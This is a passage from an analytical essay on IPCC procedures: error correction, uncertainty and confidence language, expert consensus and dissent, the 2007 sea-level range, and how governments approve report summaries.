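The IPCC had no agreed way to handle a reported error until May 2011, when it adopted its error protocol. The protocol covers mistakes of fact that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote, which would have included the 2035 date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers. Nobody can use it to add later research or to reopen a difference of opinion.

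Anyone can report an error to the IPCC's secretariat, which logs it and passes it to the current leaders of the relevant working group. If they agree that it needs no action, the secretariat tells the person who reported it and closes the case. Otherwise the leaders consult the chapter's coordinating lead authors.

When the authors accept that they made a mistake, they draft a correction for the working group's leaders to approve. If the correction needs other expertise, a review team with at least two outside experts has two months to propose one. When the authors deny the mistake, two Bureau members and at least one other expert review the passage. If the dispute continues, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. The IPCC posts agreed corrections on its website. If everyone agrees that there is an error but not on how to correct it, the IPCC can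 post a "contested erratum" to describe the claimed error and explain that the matter is unresolved.

The protocol is much better than the improvised response of January 2010, but it has two weaknesses. It sets deadlines for the later steps but none for the first decision on whether to act, so an error report could wait a long time. The log of reported errors is also internal, so outsiders can read the corrections but cannot see which complaints the IPCC rejected, or why.

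### What reviewers notice and what they miss

Reviewers are good at spotting problems that are visible in the text. In the glacier section they noticed a contradiction, a missing reference, an unsupported comparison and an overconfident forecast. They were much less likely to look up where a number came from. They could not have checked the WWF report, because the authors cited it only after the review of the second draft. The final round of comments covers only the summary, so anything authors add to a chapter at that stage may be published before any outside expert has seen it.

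Reviewers also give some chapters more attention than others. On the first draft of the 2007 impacts volume, the chapter on Australia and New Zealand received 1,376 comments and the one on North America 1,329. The Asia chapter, covering a region with more than half the world's population, received 882. A chapter that few specialists read can get through review with few objections and still be wrong. The InterAcademy Council therefore recommended recruiting reviewers for neglected subjects, including authors from other volumes. A glaciologist from the physical science team would have been an obvious choice for the Himalayan section.

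Some of the people the Council consulted feared that, if the review were open to everyone, campaigners could organise to overwhelm the authors with comments. They suggested requiring reviewers to support their objections with evidence. Sorting the comments by importance would also help, since authors could deal quickly with many copies of the same weak argument.

Banerjee and Collins chose the glacier section because it was wrong, so it is a poor basis for judging the whole system. Their count cannot show how often IPCC authors report changes that they have not made. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency looked for errors in the 2007 impacts volume and concluded that they did not affect the assessment's key findings. This is reassuring about the assessment, but it doesn't show how much of its accuracy came from the review rather than from the authors' own care.

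The number of comments is therefore a poor guide to how well reviewers tested a particular claim. An outsider can learn more by picking the most important claim, finding the objections to it and comparing the second draft with the published text. Anyone who had done this for the Himalayan glaciers in 2007 would have found Saltz's objection, the authors' admission that they had missed it, and the same contradiction in the published text.

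## Stating how certain the findings are

The glacier passage used the word "likely" without a calculated probability behind it. The IPCC's calibrated uncertainty language is supposed to prevent this by fixing the meaning of each certainty term in advance. As the IPCC (2010) noted when it last revised the scheme, common terms can mean different things in different disciplines and languages.

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules in four pages. It defines two scales. Confidence is a judgement of how well founded a finding is, and likelihood is a probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that heads has a 50% chance. Someone asked about a football match between two unfamiliar teams might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because they have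 almost no evidence.

### Confidence

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way. The authors then rate agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings place the finding in one of nine cells, which affects what they can say about it:

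| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
| Low agreement | Evidence and agreement terms only | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

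Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises towards the top right of the grid, but no cell has a fixed level, so two teams could put a finding in the same cell and give it different confidence levels. Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean an 80% chance of being right. Authors should report findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and should explain why.

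Each chapter must also give a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind its key findings, so that outsiders can see the basis for each rating instead of having to trust it.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and then become too sure of it. They suggest that each author write down their own estimate before the discussion begins.

### Likelihood

The likelihood scale has seven standard terms and three optional ones:

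| Term | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Standard |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Optional |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Standard |
| Likely | 66–100% | Standard |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | Optional |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Standard |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Standard |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Standard |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | Optional |
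| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Standard |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is "likely" as well as "very likely". Authors should choose the most informative wording and give the probability itself when they know enough. They can derive the probability from observations, models or a formal survey of experts. If they state a likelihood without a confidence level, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high.

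Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. If they barely understand a process, they should report only the evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they should give a confidence level where they can. They can give a likelihood only if they have at least a numerical range or a probability for an event. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can state the finding as a fact, without qualifiers.

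### From the 2000 guidance to the seventh assessment

Richard Moss and the climatologist Stephen Schneider wrote the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty in 2000, for its third assessment. They attached probabilities to confidence levels, so that "high confidence" meant 67 to 95%. The physical scientists used a separate set of likelihood words. In 2001 they concluded that greenhouse gases were "likely" to have caused most of the previous fifty years' warming. "Likely" then meant a 66 to 90% chance, as *Science* reported. In 1995 the IPCC had said only that "the balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence on climate.

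For the fourth assessment, the IPCC (2005) issued new guidance that offered several ways to express certainty, and the working groups chose different ones. "High confidence" now meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and "likely" covered any probability above 66%. The InterAcademy Council complained in 2010 that authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence, some of them too vague to refute.

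The 2010 note gave all three working groups a common scheme and removed the numbers from the confidence scale, so "high confidence" means different things in the 2007 and 2013 reports. Likelihood words are easier to compare across reports. The IPCC rated the human contribution to recent warming "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet, a slightly different claim that needed no qualifier.

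The IPCC kept the 2010 note for its sixth assessment, although critics had complained that it was used inconsistently (Janzwood, *Confident, likely, or both?*). It has not replaced the note for the seventh assessment either, and its *Background material* (2026) for a February workshop still cites the note as the basis for confidence statements. A first draft of the seventh assessment's physical science volume was ready for expert review in August (IPCC, 2026).

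*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper that the IPCC has not endorsed, proposes basing confidence levels on systematic reviews, which search for and select studies by a stated method. Michael Mastrandrea, the 2010 note's first author, is a co-author. The paper also suggests using GRADE, a framework best known from medicine, in which reviewers check a body of evidence for five weaknesses: bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and the tendency of journals to publish only some results. The proposal would make it easier for an outsider to see why a team chose "medium" over "high".

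### A worked example: the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Nobody has measured a collapse, although sediments and ice cores record abrupt changes in it during the last ice age.

Assessors first define the outcome, such as an abrupt collapse of the circulation before 2100. They then review evidence from models, the distant past and direct measurements, which have been continuous only since 2004. Most models used for the 2013 report projected that the circulation would weaken this century without collapsing. Assessors thought this agreement was enough to assign a probability, and the report called a collapse "very unlikely", meaning a 0–10% chance.

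The 2021 report gave a different rating: "medium confidence" that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100, with no probability attached. The models still showed no collapse in that period, but the report expressed doubt that they represented the circulation's stability properly or took enough account of meltwater from Greenland. This is structural uncertainty, the possibility that a model omits or misrepresents something important.

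In its 2021 report, the IPCC rated related findings about the Atlantic overturning circulation separately. The circulation was "very likely" to weaken, but the IPCC had "low confidence" in the size of the trend. If the circulation did collapse, abrupt shifts in regional weather and rainfall were "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend rating an event's effects separately from its chance of happening when the consequences would be severe, because scientists may know much more about the effects.

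An official who had planned for a chance of at most 10% no longer had an upper limit. The 2021 wording was a more honest description of the evidence, but it was harder to use in a calculation.

### What the probabilities imply

Suppose a report contains 100 findings rated "very likely", meaning that each has at least a 90% chance of being true. If the ratings are correct, up to ten of the findings should prove false on average, or five if the true probabilities average 95%. One false finding therefore doesn't prove that the ratings were exaggerated. If no findings ever proved false, the ratings were probably too cautious.

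If 100 independent findings each had exactly a 90% chance of being true, between four and sixteen would usually be false, with the number varying by chance. But IPCC findings often rest on the same models, so a single flaw in those models could lead to many more false findings.

Probabilities also shrink when a warning depends on a chain of events. If a disaster requires three independent steps, each with a 70% chance, its probability is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The disaster is then less likely than not, even though each step is "likely". If each step has a 90% chance, the probability is about 73%.

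The steps in a real chain are seldom independent. If the same conditions tend to produce all three steps, the probability of the whole chain could be as high as 70%. If the steps tend to exclude one another, it could be as low as 10%. The calculation also covers only one route to the disaster, and any others would raise the total probability.

### How readers understand the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the likelihood words as the IPCC intends. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group had no guidance, and another could click a button to see the IPCC's table. Two more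 groups saw a probability range beside every term, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower one.

Readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A quarter of those who saw no figures in the text thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. The table helped only a little, raising the share of readers' ranges that fell wholly within the IPCC's from 6% to 13.5% for the four main terms. Printing figures beside the words helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

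According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), Budescu's team found the same problem in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans. They then ran a much larger study, published in 2014, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports almost 11,000 valid responses. Half the design repeated the IPCC's practice, with the table available to readers, and the other half added figures to every sentence. The results of the 2009 and 2014 studies were:

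| Term | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, 2009: words only | Median estimate, 2009: with figures | Estimates within IPCC range, 2014: words and table | Estimates within IPCC range, 2014: with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

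Printing each term's numerical range in the sentence roughly doubled the share of correct interpretations for the two most extreme terms. But for every term, most of the readers' estimates still fell outside the printed range.

Verma, Howgego and Padma quote Budescu's fear that this misreading would dilute the IPCC's message. It does so when the IPCC calls something harmful "very likely", because readers think the harm is less likely than the IPCC intended. When the IPCC calls a catastrophe "very unlikely", the same error makes the danger seem greater than intended. The surveys tested members of the public, and officials who regularly use IPCC reports may interpret these terms more accurately.

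Budescu and colleagues also noticed that readers could disagree about the event itself. The 2007 report called a "large abrupt transition" in the Atlantic circulation very unlikely, but readers might differ on what counts as large or abrupt. Giving the probability as a number does not fix this, so authors need to define the event as well as state its probability.

Another remedy is to redefine the terms to match ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived new ranges from American readers' answers and tested them on British and Australian readers. About 26% of these readers' estimates matched the IPCC's ranges, compared with 41 to 50% for the new ranges. Part of the gain arises because one new version of "very likely" runs from 75 to 100%, which is easier to match than the IPCC's 90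 to 100%. The wider range would also leave the IPCC with a weaker term for its stronger findings.

The IPCC amended its guidance partly in response to the 2009 experiment, according to *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, which a later collaborator of Budescu's wrote for Shaping Tomorrow's World. But authors still don't have to print figures beside the words, and the 2021 physical science summary explained the scale in a footnote. The experiments are a good reason to print the figures every time, which would add a few characters per finding and leave the authors' judgements unchanged.

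### Criticisms of the scheme

Even IPCC authors have trouble separating the likelihood and confidence scales. In a survey by Kause and colleagues (2022), they gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it was paired with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". For other readers, the greater danger is mistaking "low confidence" for "improbable". In 2021 the IPCC said it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and gave this projection "low confidence". The rating reflected how poorly scientists understood the ice sheets, not a judgment that such a rise was nearly impossible.

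Authors could reduce the confusion by saying why confidence is low in the same sentence as the finding, instead of only in the chapter. Merging the scales would not solve the problem, since a well-studied improbable event differs from a poorly understood one.

The working groups also use the scales differently. Physical scientists use likelihood more, while those writing about impacts and cutting emissions rely mainly on confidence. Kause and colleagues found that physical scientists knew the guidance better and followed it more often. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a physicist may have decades of measurements and many model runs, but nobody can calculate the probability of a future climate policy in the same way. However, the grid is defined so loosely that teams can also rate similar evidence differently, and the difference in subject matter doesn't justify that.

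A third criticism is that the scheme draws attention away from the worst outcomes. There can be up to a one-in-three chance that the true value falls outside a "likely" range, and readers may mistake the top of the range for the worst case. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections, for example, left out part of the possible contribution from ice sheets. Authors also have a reason to omit poorly understood dangers, because they are supposed to report low-confidence findings only for major concerns.

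The 2010 note does encourage authors to describe improbable outcomes with severe consequences, in words if they have no numbers, as in the two-metre sea-level case. Participants in the scoping meeting for the seventh assessment also suggested tipping points as a topic for all three working groups, according to the IPCC (2025). The rules allow authors to report extreme risks but do not ensure that they will.

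*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that terms such as "unlikely" may lead readers to doubt the evidence and to doubt that scientists agree. If so, an IPCC author who calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" may make a well-supported estimate sound disputed. Writing "up to a 10% chance" instead avoids the negative word.

### Catastrophes without a precedent

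Forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened have no track record, so authors can only base a probability on untested models or expert judgement. Much of the uncertainty is structural, a kind that Mastrandrea and colleagues say experts tend to underestimate. A precise probability may therefore reflect the model's assumptions more than the danger.

Confidence is easier to judge because it depends on evidence that already exists. Reviewers can check how many studies support a finding, how good they are and whether they use independent methods. If there are few good studies and they disagree, the authors can write "limited evidence, low agreement" without inventing a number. They could do the same for claims about AI systems that nobody has built. The confidence scale can still mislead, because researchers may agree with one another due to a shared, untested assumption, much as the followers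 of Goldman's guru agree because they all believe whatever he says.

The IPCC's likelihood terms are also too coarse for very rare disasters. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from one chance in a hundred down to zero. For a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, a one-in-a-hundred chance means an expected toll of one million deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 100. Both get the same label, though a government would want to spend very different amounts on preventing them.

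A confidence rating doesn't supply the missing probability either, so governments still have to decide how much risk to accept. Authors can help by rating the consequences separately from the chance of the event. For instance, scientists can estimate how much a given amount of smoke would cool the continents without knowing the probability of a nuclear war.

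## Reaching agreement and recording dissent

IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding by weighing the evidence and the level of agreement, and ministers often hear only that "the experts agree." How much that agreement supports a finding depends on how it came about. Scientists may agree because the evidence strongly supports the finding, but also because they share a sponsor or don't want to look divided.

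### When agreement is evidence

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller accepts the intuition behind Goldman's test of independence but thinks the test is too crude. Experts who argue with one another influence each other's views, but they usually reach better-founded conclusions than they would have alone. Members of large research groups also divide up the work, so they have to rely on each other's results. Miller cares more about whether the experts' evidence is varied than about whether they have influenced each other.

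Miller proposes trusting a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it, and gives three conditions that a group can meet to varying degrees. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their main terms. They must have several kinds of evidence that all appear to support the conclusion, and must not ignore any that seems to contradict it. They must also be socially diverse, including in their employers and funders, so that no common interest could account for the agreement.

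Delegates at a 1994 UN population conference in Cairo agreed on a document but not on a shared meaning, because each of them could interpret key terms such as "reproductive rights" differently. To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines that many studies of different kinds have all found passive smoking harmless, and that tobacco companies turn out to have funded them all. The evidence would be as varied as before, but nobody would still trust the consensus.

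Experts must also be free to disagree. Soviet biologists risked being sent to a labour camp if they rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity, so their support for it was no evidence that it was true. In most fields a dissenter risks losing only a grant or an invitation, and that risk is harder for an outsider to see.

Unanimity can be suspicious. Miller imagines 100 people who each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim. If they decide separately, the chance that more than 90 of them accept it is about 97%, but the chance that all 100 do is only about 0.6%. A committee of twelve such people would all accept it little more than half the time. Everyone may well agree when the evidence is overwhelming, but a large panel with no dissenters on a disputed question may have discouraged dissent.

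Miller's history of peptic ulcers is a good test of the conditions. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers, although bacteria cause most of them. The mistake persisted for several unrelated reasons. A 1954 paper by a prominent scientist seemed to rule out bacteria, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for them to survive, and drug companies could earn more from long-term antacids than from one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to make his case. He and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

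An outsider applying Miller's conditions in 1980 might well have trusted the consensus that acid caused ulcers. The researchers shared their terms and standards, and those who agreed had different interests. The consensus failed the condition on contrary evidence, because the mainstream had dismissed challenges from supporters of the bacterial theory. But to see that failure, an outsider would have had to know about the challengers, who had little standing in the field. A published record of dissent would have helped more than a count of the researchers who agreed.

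The IPCC's 2007 finding that humans had very likely caused most of the recent warming meets Miller's conditions better. According to a presentation from UCAR, an American consortium of universities that study the atmosphere, the physical science volume had 152 lead authors from more than 30 countries and over 650 expert reviewers. The evidence was also varied. The oceans had warmed and ice had melted, while the stratosphere had cooled, which a brighter sun would not have caused. The same authors had no comparable evidence about the future of the ice sheets, so an outsider has to apply the conditions to each finding separately.

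### Hiding disagreement

Experts sometimes present a united front while disagreeing in private. *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, by the philosopher John Beatty (2006), examines a panel of mostly leading geneticists that advised on the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. The US National Academy of Sciences published the panel's report in 1956. As Miller recounts the case, the report concealed major disagreements about which doses were safe. The geneticists feared that if they appeared divided, physicists would claim authority over radiation safety, and they believed that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

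The panel would have had both motives for looking united whatever the evidence on how radiation affects genes, so readers could learn very little from its unanimity. Officials also lost information they could have used. When geneticists disagree about a safe dose, a cautious official has a reason to set a lower limit, or to pay for more research before raising it.

*On Masks and Masking* (2022) similarly argues that, during COVID-19, concern that people would stop following public health advice led to an overemphasis on the risks to children and, with it, to school closures. Officials who don't know that experts disagree about a risk cannot sensibly decide whether to accept that risk.

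### Five ways to handle disagreement

Experts who cannot agree on a number can publish the full range of credible estimates. The IPCC did this in 2007 for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, with a best estimate of about 3°C, and said it could not exclude much higher values. A full range lets a cautious government plan for the worst credible case. But it can include careless estimates alongside careful ones, and it does not show how many experts support each.

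In structured expert elicitation, an interviewer asks each expert separately for probabilities and reasons, then combines the answers by a fixed rule. In some versions, the experts first answer test questions with known answers, and those who do well are given more weight. In 2019 a team led by the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber used elicitation to question 22 experts about the ice sheets. For 5°C of warming, the experts' combined median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a one-in-twenty chance of more than 178 centimetres. Elicitation protects individual judgements from group pressure, but it cannot correct an assumption that all the experts share, and the result also depends on who chose the experts.

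A minority statement suits disputes about emphasis or interpretation, which a numerical range can't express. Dissenters explain their objection in their own words, as Ireland's representative did in the interim AI safety report, which has a page for differing views. Readers can't tell from the statement whether other members privately share the objection or whether the majority has a good answer to it, though a short reply from the majority would help with the latter.

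A footnote can attach an objection to the exact sentence in dispute. It is easy to add and may be enough for a disagreement over one figure, but it leaves hardly any room to explain the objection, and many readers will skip it.

Finally, authors can leave the disputed matter out. This avoids false precision about something nobody understands, but readers may assume the omitted risk is small. Authors who omit something should at least give the reason next to the number it affects.

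### The West Antarctic ice sheet

The best-studied example of such an omission concerns the West Antarctic ice sheet. Its complete loss would raise sea levels by about five metres, probably over centuries or longer. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed scientists and analysed IPCC documents to learn why the IPCC's treatment of the ice sheet changed so much between two reports.

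In 2001 the IPCC expected the ice sheet to remain stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it might shrink after that. Over the next few years, scientists observed parts of it changing much faster than the models allowed. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, while others concluded that the models were missing something important about how ice flows into the sea.

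*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) says the 2007 report had at least four options. It could have used the existing models and warned readers about their flaws, published several rough estimates side by side, called its total a probable minimum, or counted only what could be calculated reasonably well and assumed that the ice would keep flowing at its recent rate. The report took the last option.

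The IPCC (2007) chapter calculates sea level rise by adding up the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of glaciers, and the balance of snowfall and melting on the surface of the ice sheets. It adds a constant 0.32 millimetres a year, or about 3.5 centimetres over 110 years, for the recent speeding up of the ice. The total rise is between 18 and 59 centimetres by the 2090s, across six scenarios for future emissions.

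They also calculated a case in which the ice sped up as the planet warmed, which raised the upper limits by 10 to 20 centimetres. They left this case out of the main range because they could not judge how likely it was.

The IPCC's summary disclosed the omission. The table heading says the figures exclude "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text below adds that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that the IPCC could not give an upper bound for sea-level rise.

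Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, complained that people still often quoted 59 centimetres as the maximum without qualification. Comparing the figures with those in the 2001 report was also misleading. The upper limit for every scenario was now lower, mainly because the new report treated the uncertainties differently. Scientists had become less sure about the ice, but a reader could easily have concluded from the lower limits that they had become less worried about sea-level rise.

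In a letter to *Science*, Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the working group, and several colleagues objected to the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk (summarised in India Environment Portal, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, 2008). They could point out that the IPCC report openly said there was no consensus on the ice.

The interviews support Solomon on the motive, since nobody told O'Reilly and colleagues of any pressure to agree, but Oppenheimer has the better case on the presentation. People repeat a number in a table more widely than the sentence that qualifies it, and the IPCC authors could have included the possible extra ice loss in the range. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* shows how easy this would have been, with a chart that extends the IPCC's range upwards using a lighter bar for that loss.

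O'Reilly and colleagues attribute the omission mainly to the new observations, but also blame how the IPCC had organised its chapters and writing teams. The same assessment's volume on impacts did present a range of outcomes for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and rated its confidence in them.

Judith Curry, a climate scientist who has often criticised the IPCC, blames overconfidence in 2001 and the failure in 2007 to explain what had changed (*On the rapid disintegration of projections*, 2012). She would have published all the plausible scenarios, even rough ones. O'Reilly and colleagues also suggest that the IPCC authors could have published the range and stressed how little they agreed. Michael Oppenheimer, who was an IPCC author and a leading critic of the 2007 range, co-wrote both historical studies, so his agreement with a critic like Curry is stronger evidence than the agreement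 between those studies.

By 2010, RealClimate reported, several other assessments had concluded that the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100. The IPCC's 2013 report included faster ice flow and gave a likely rise of 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100 for the highest emissions. It added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could contribute several tenths of a metre more. The 2021 report gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres for very high emissions. It also included the low-confidence projection approaching two metres, which was based partly on Bamber's elicitation.

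The IPCC moved from leaving the disputed part out to publishing it with a label. The later figures show that the upper limit of the 2007 range was a poor guide to what experts thought possible, although nobody will know until 2100 whether the range was too low.

### The claim that assessments lean towards caution

Brysse and colleagues believe that the ice-sheet omission was part of a pattern, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the effect is stronger in groups writing assessments than in individuals.

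Scientists are also criticized more for a false alarm than for a missed danger. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman promised that the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which campaigners had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

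Two scientists they interviewed described this caution. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many scenarios scientists' own best guesses were more severe than those in recent IPCC reports. Neil Harris, a contributor to two IPCC assessments, thought each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. Political attacks on climate scientists might explain some of this caution, but Brysse and colleagues found a similar reluctance among geologists in the 1980s, when some resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. No industry had a stake in that question.

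There are also examples of the opposite. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than followed, and the false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers greatly exaggerated how fast they were melting. The IPCC's 2007 statements on hurricanes were slightly stronger than those a panel of ten specialists made three years later. These cases show that the bias is not always in one direction, but they do not rule out a general tendency toward understatement.

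In *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, the economist Richard Tol (2022) says the IPCC avoids anything that would embarrass its member governments. He complains that its 2021–22 reports made the future look worse by relying heavily on high-emission scenarios that assume an implausible return to coal. He also says its summaries have left out economists' relatively low estimates of climate damage. Tol is a longstanding critic of the IPCC, and his own papers are among those he thinks it neglected.

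But Tol also observes that the IPCC's scenarios contain no wars and assume that poor countries will catch up with rich ones, which makes the future look better. If he is right, the direction of the error depends on the subject. Authors may understate a physical danger they can't model and still rely on emission scenarios that are too high. Brysse's explanation fits the ice sheets well, but it doesn't justify adjusting every IPCC finding upwards.

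### Past projections and what happened

The claim of excessive caution rests partly on comparisons between old projections and later measurements. Three of them are:

| Projection | Period | Projected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming, IPCC reports from 1990 onwards | 1990–2005 | 0.15–0.3°C per decade | About 0.2°C per decade |
| Sea-level rise, 2001 report | 1993–2006 | Under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year |
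| Sea-level rise, 1995 report | About 30 years from the mid-1990s | Almost 8 cm | About 9 cm |

The IPCC made the warming comparison itself. Brysse and colleagues take the 2001 sea-level figures from a 2007 paper by Stefan Rahmstorf and others. The third comparison comes from a 2025 study led by Torbjörn Törnqvist.

Temperature projections have mostly been accurate. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections that climate modellers had published between 1970 and 2007, including those in IPCC reports. Ten matched the observed warming. A model can describe the climate correctly and still project the wrong temperature if emissions turn out higher or lower than assumed. After the team allowed for this, 14 of the 17 matched. These results are little evidence of a general bias towards caution.

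The sea-level record fits the claim better, but fourteen years is a short period for measuring sea level. The IPCC's 2007 chapter estimated that natural variation might account for about 1 millimetre a year of the rise between 1993 and 2003, which would explain most of the gap in the table. However, the sea rose by about 3.7 millimetres a year between 2006 and 2018, so the faster rise persisted.

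The 1995 projection came close to the right total partly by luck. According to Törnqvist's team, it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated something else. Ice sheets were also the weak point in 2007.

Brysse and colleagues also cite the Copenhagen Diagnosis, a 2009 review that found sea level and Arctic ice changing faster than expected. They call it an independent analysis by a different group, although they note that it used much of the same data as Rahmstorf's team. But Rahmstorf was one of its 26 authors, so by Goldman's standard its agreement with his earlier paper adds little evidence.

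### More accurate, or only more widely accepted?

The IPCC's procedures cannot explain the success of the temperature projections, because the physics was already sound and individual modellers were making good projections in the 1970s, before the IPCC existed. On this question, the IPCC mainly added acceptance, by getting scientists from many countries to examine the same evidence and put their names to the result. That acceptance is valuable because even accurate projections cannot protect people if governments ignore them.

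The case that criticism improves accuracy is stronger. Of the sea-level papers that RealClimate listed in 2010, only one disputed that the rise by 2100 could exceed a metre. Its authors withdrew it after RealClimate publicly pointed out numerical errors that the journal's review had missed.

The value of seeking agreement is more doubtful. On the ice sheets, it led the 2007 authors to a range that they could defend but that readers could misunderstand. Expert elicitation and published ranges later gave governments more information about the same danger, even though the experts still disagreed. An assessment body that wants its findings to be accurate as well as accepted should therefore keep individual judgements visible after the group agrees on its wording.

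The IPCC could also test whether its authors' discussions improve their estimates. Its guidance already suggests that authors write down their own estimates before they meet. If the IPCC published these, without names if necessary, anyone could later check whether the group's figure was more accurate than the individual estimates. Publishing them in 2007 would also have shown readers how many authors expected the sea to rise by more than 59 centimetres.

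## Government approval of the findings

After IPCC authors settle their findings, they must agree on the summary with governments, sentence by sentence. This gives the summary political standing, but it also lets governments with a stake in the findings change how the summary presents them.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC's procedures define three kinds of endorsement, which readers often confuse:

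| Procedure | What it covers | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Every Summary for Policymakers | Discuss and agree on each line |
| Adoption | The longer part of the synthesis report | Endorse it section by section, about a page at a time |
| Acceptance | The full volumes, with all their chapters | Agree that the volume is comprehensive, objective and balanced |

A full volume has to carry a statement on its cover that the working group accepted it but did not approve it in detail. Citing a sentence from a chapter as the agreed view of the world's governments is therefore a mistake.

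The synthesis report combines the findings of a whole assessment, and governments consider it in one session of five to seven working days. They provisionally approve its summary of five to ten pages and then adopt the longer report of 30 to 50 pages. If the two don't match, the authors revise the longer report.

After governments have accepted the volume, authors may change a chapter only to make minor edits or to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list the changes in writing. Most readers would expect the summary to be changed to match the chapter instead. Under the procedures, however, approval means that the summary is consistent with the chapters, so in principle the later changes should be small.

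### Inside an approval session

The working group's scientific leaders chair the session, and chapter authors attend to answer questions. Delegates see a sentence from the draft on a screen and propose changes. The authors explain what the evidence supports, and the chair moves to the next sentence once nobody objects. Observer organisations can attend and may speak if the chair invites them, but only governments take part in the decision.

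The written rules give the authors little power. The only provision is that the coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. By convention, the chairs do not accept a sentence that the authors say contradicts their chapter, so the authors can in effect block a false statement. They have much less power to prevent a deletion, because omitting a finding doesn't contradict it.

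When delegates cannot agree, the chair sends them to a contact group, usually led by two countries, or to an informal "huddle". *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026), from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent service that reports on UN environmental talks, describes a Bangkok meeting that needed a huddle just to settle its agenda. Small groups save time, but a country with only one delegate cannot follow two at once.

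Under the IPCC's principles, governments must use their best endeavours to reach consensus on a report. If they fail, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Scientific disagreements go into the report, and disagreements about policy or procedure go into the record of the session. One government therefore cannot formally block a summary, but in practice chairs keep looking for wording that everyone will accept, which gives a stubborn delegation considerable leverage.

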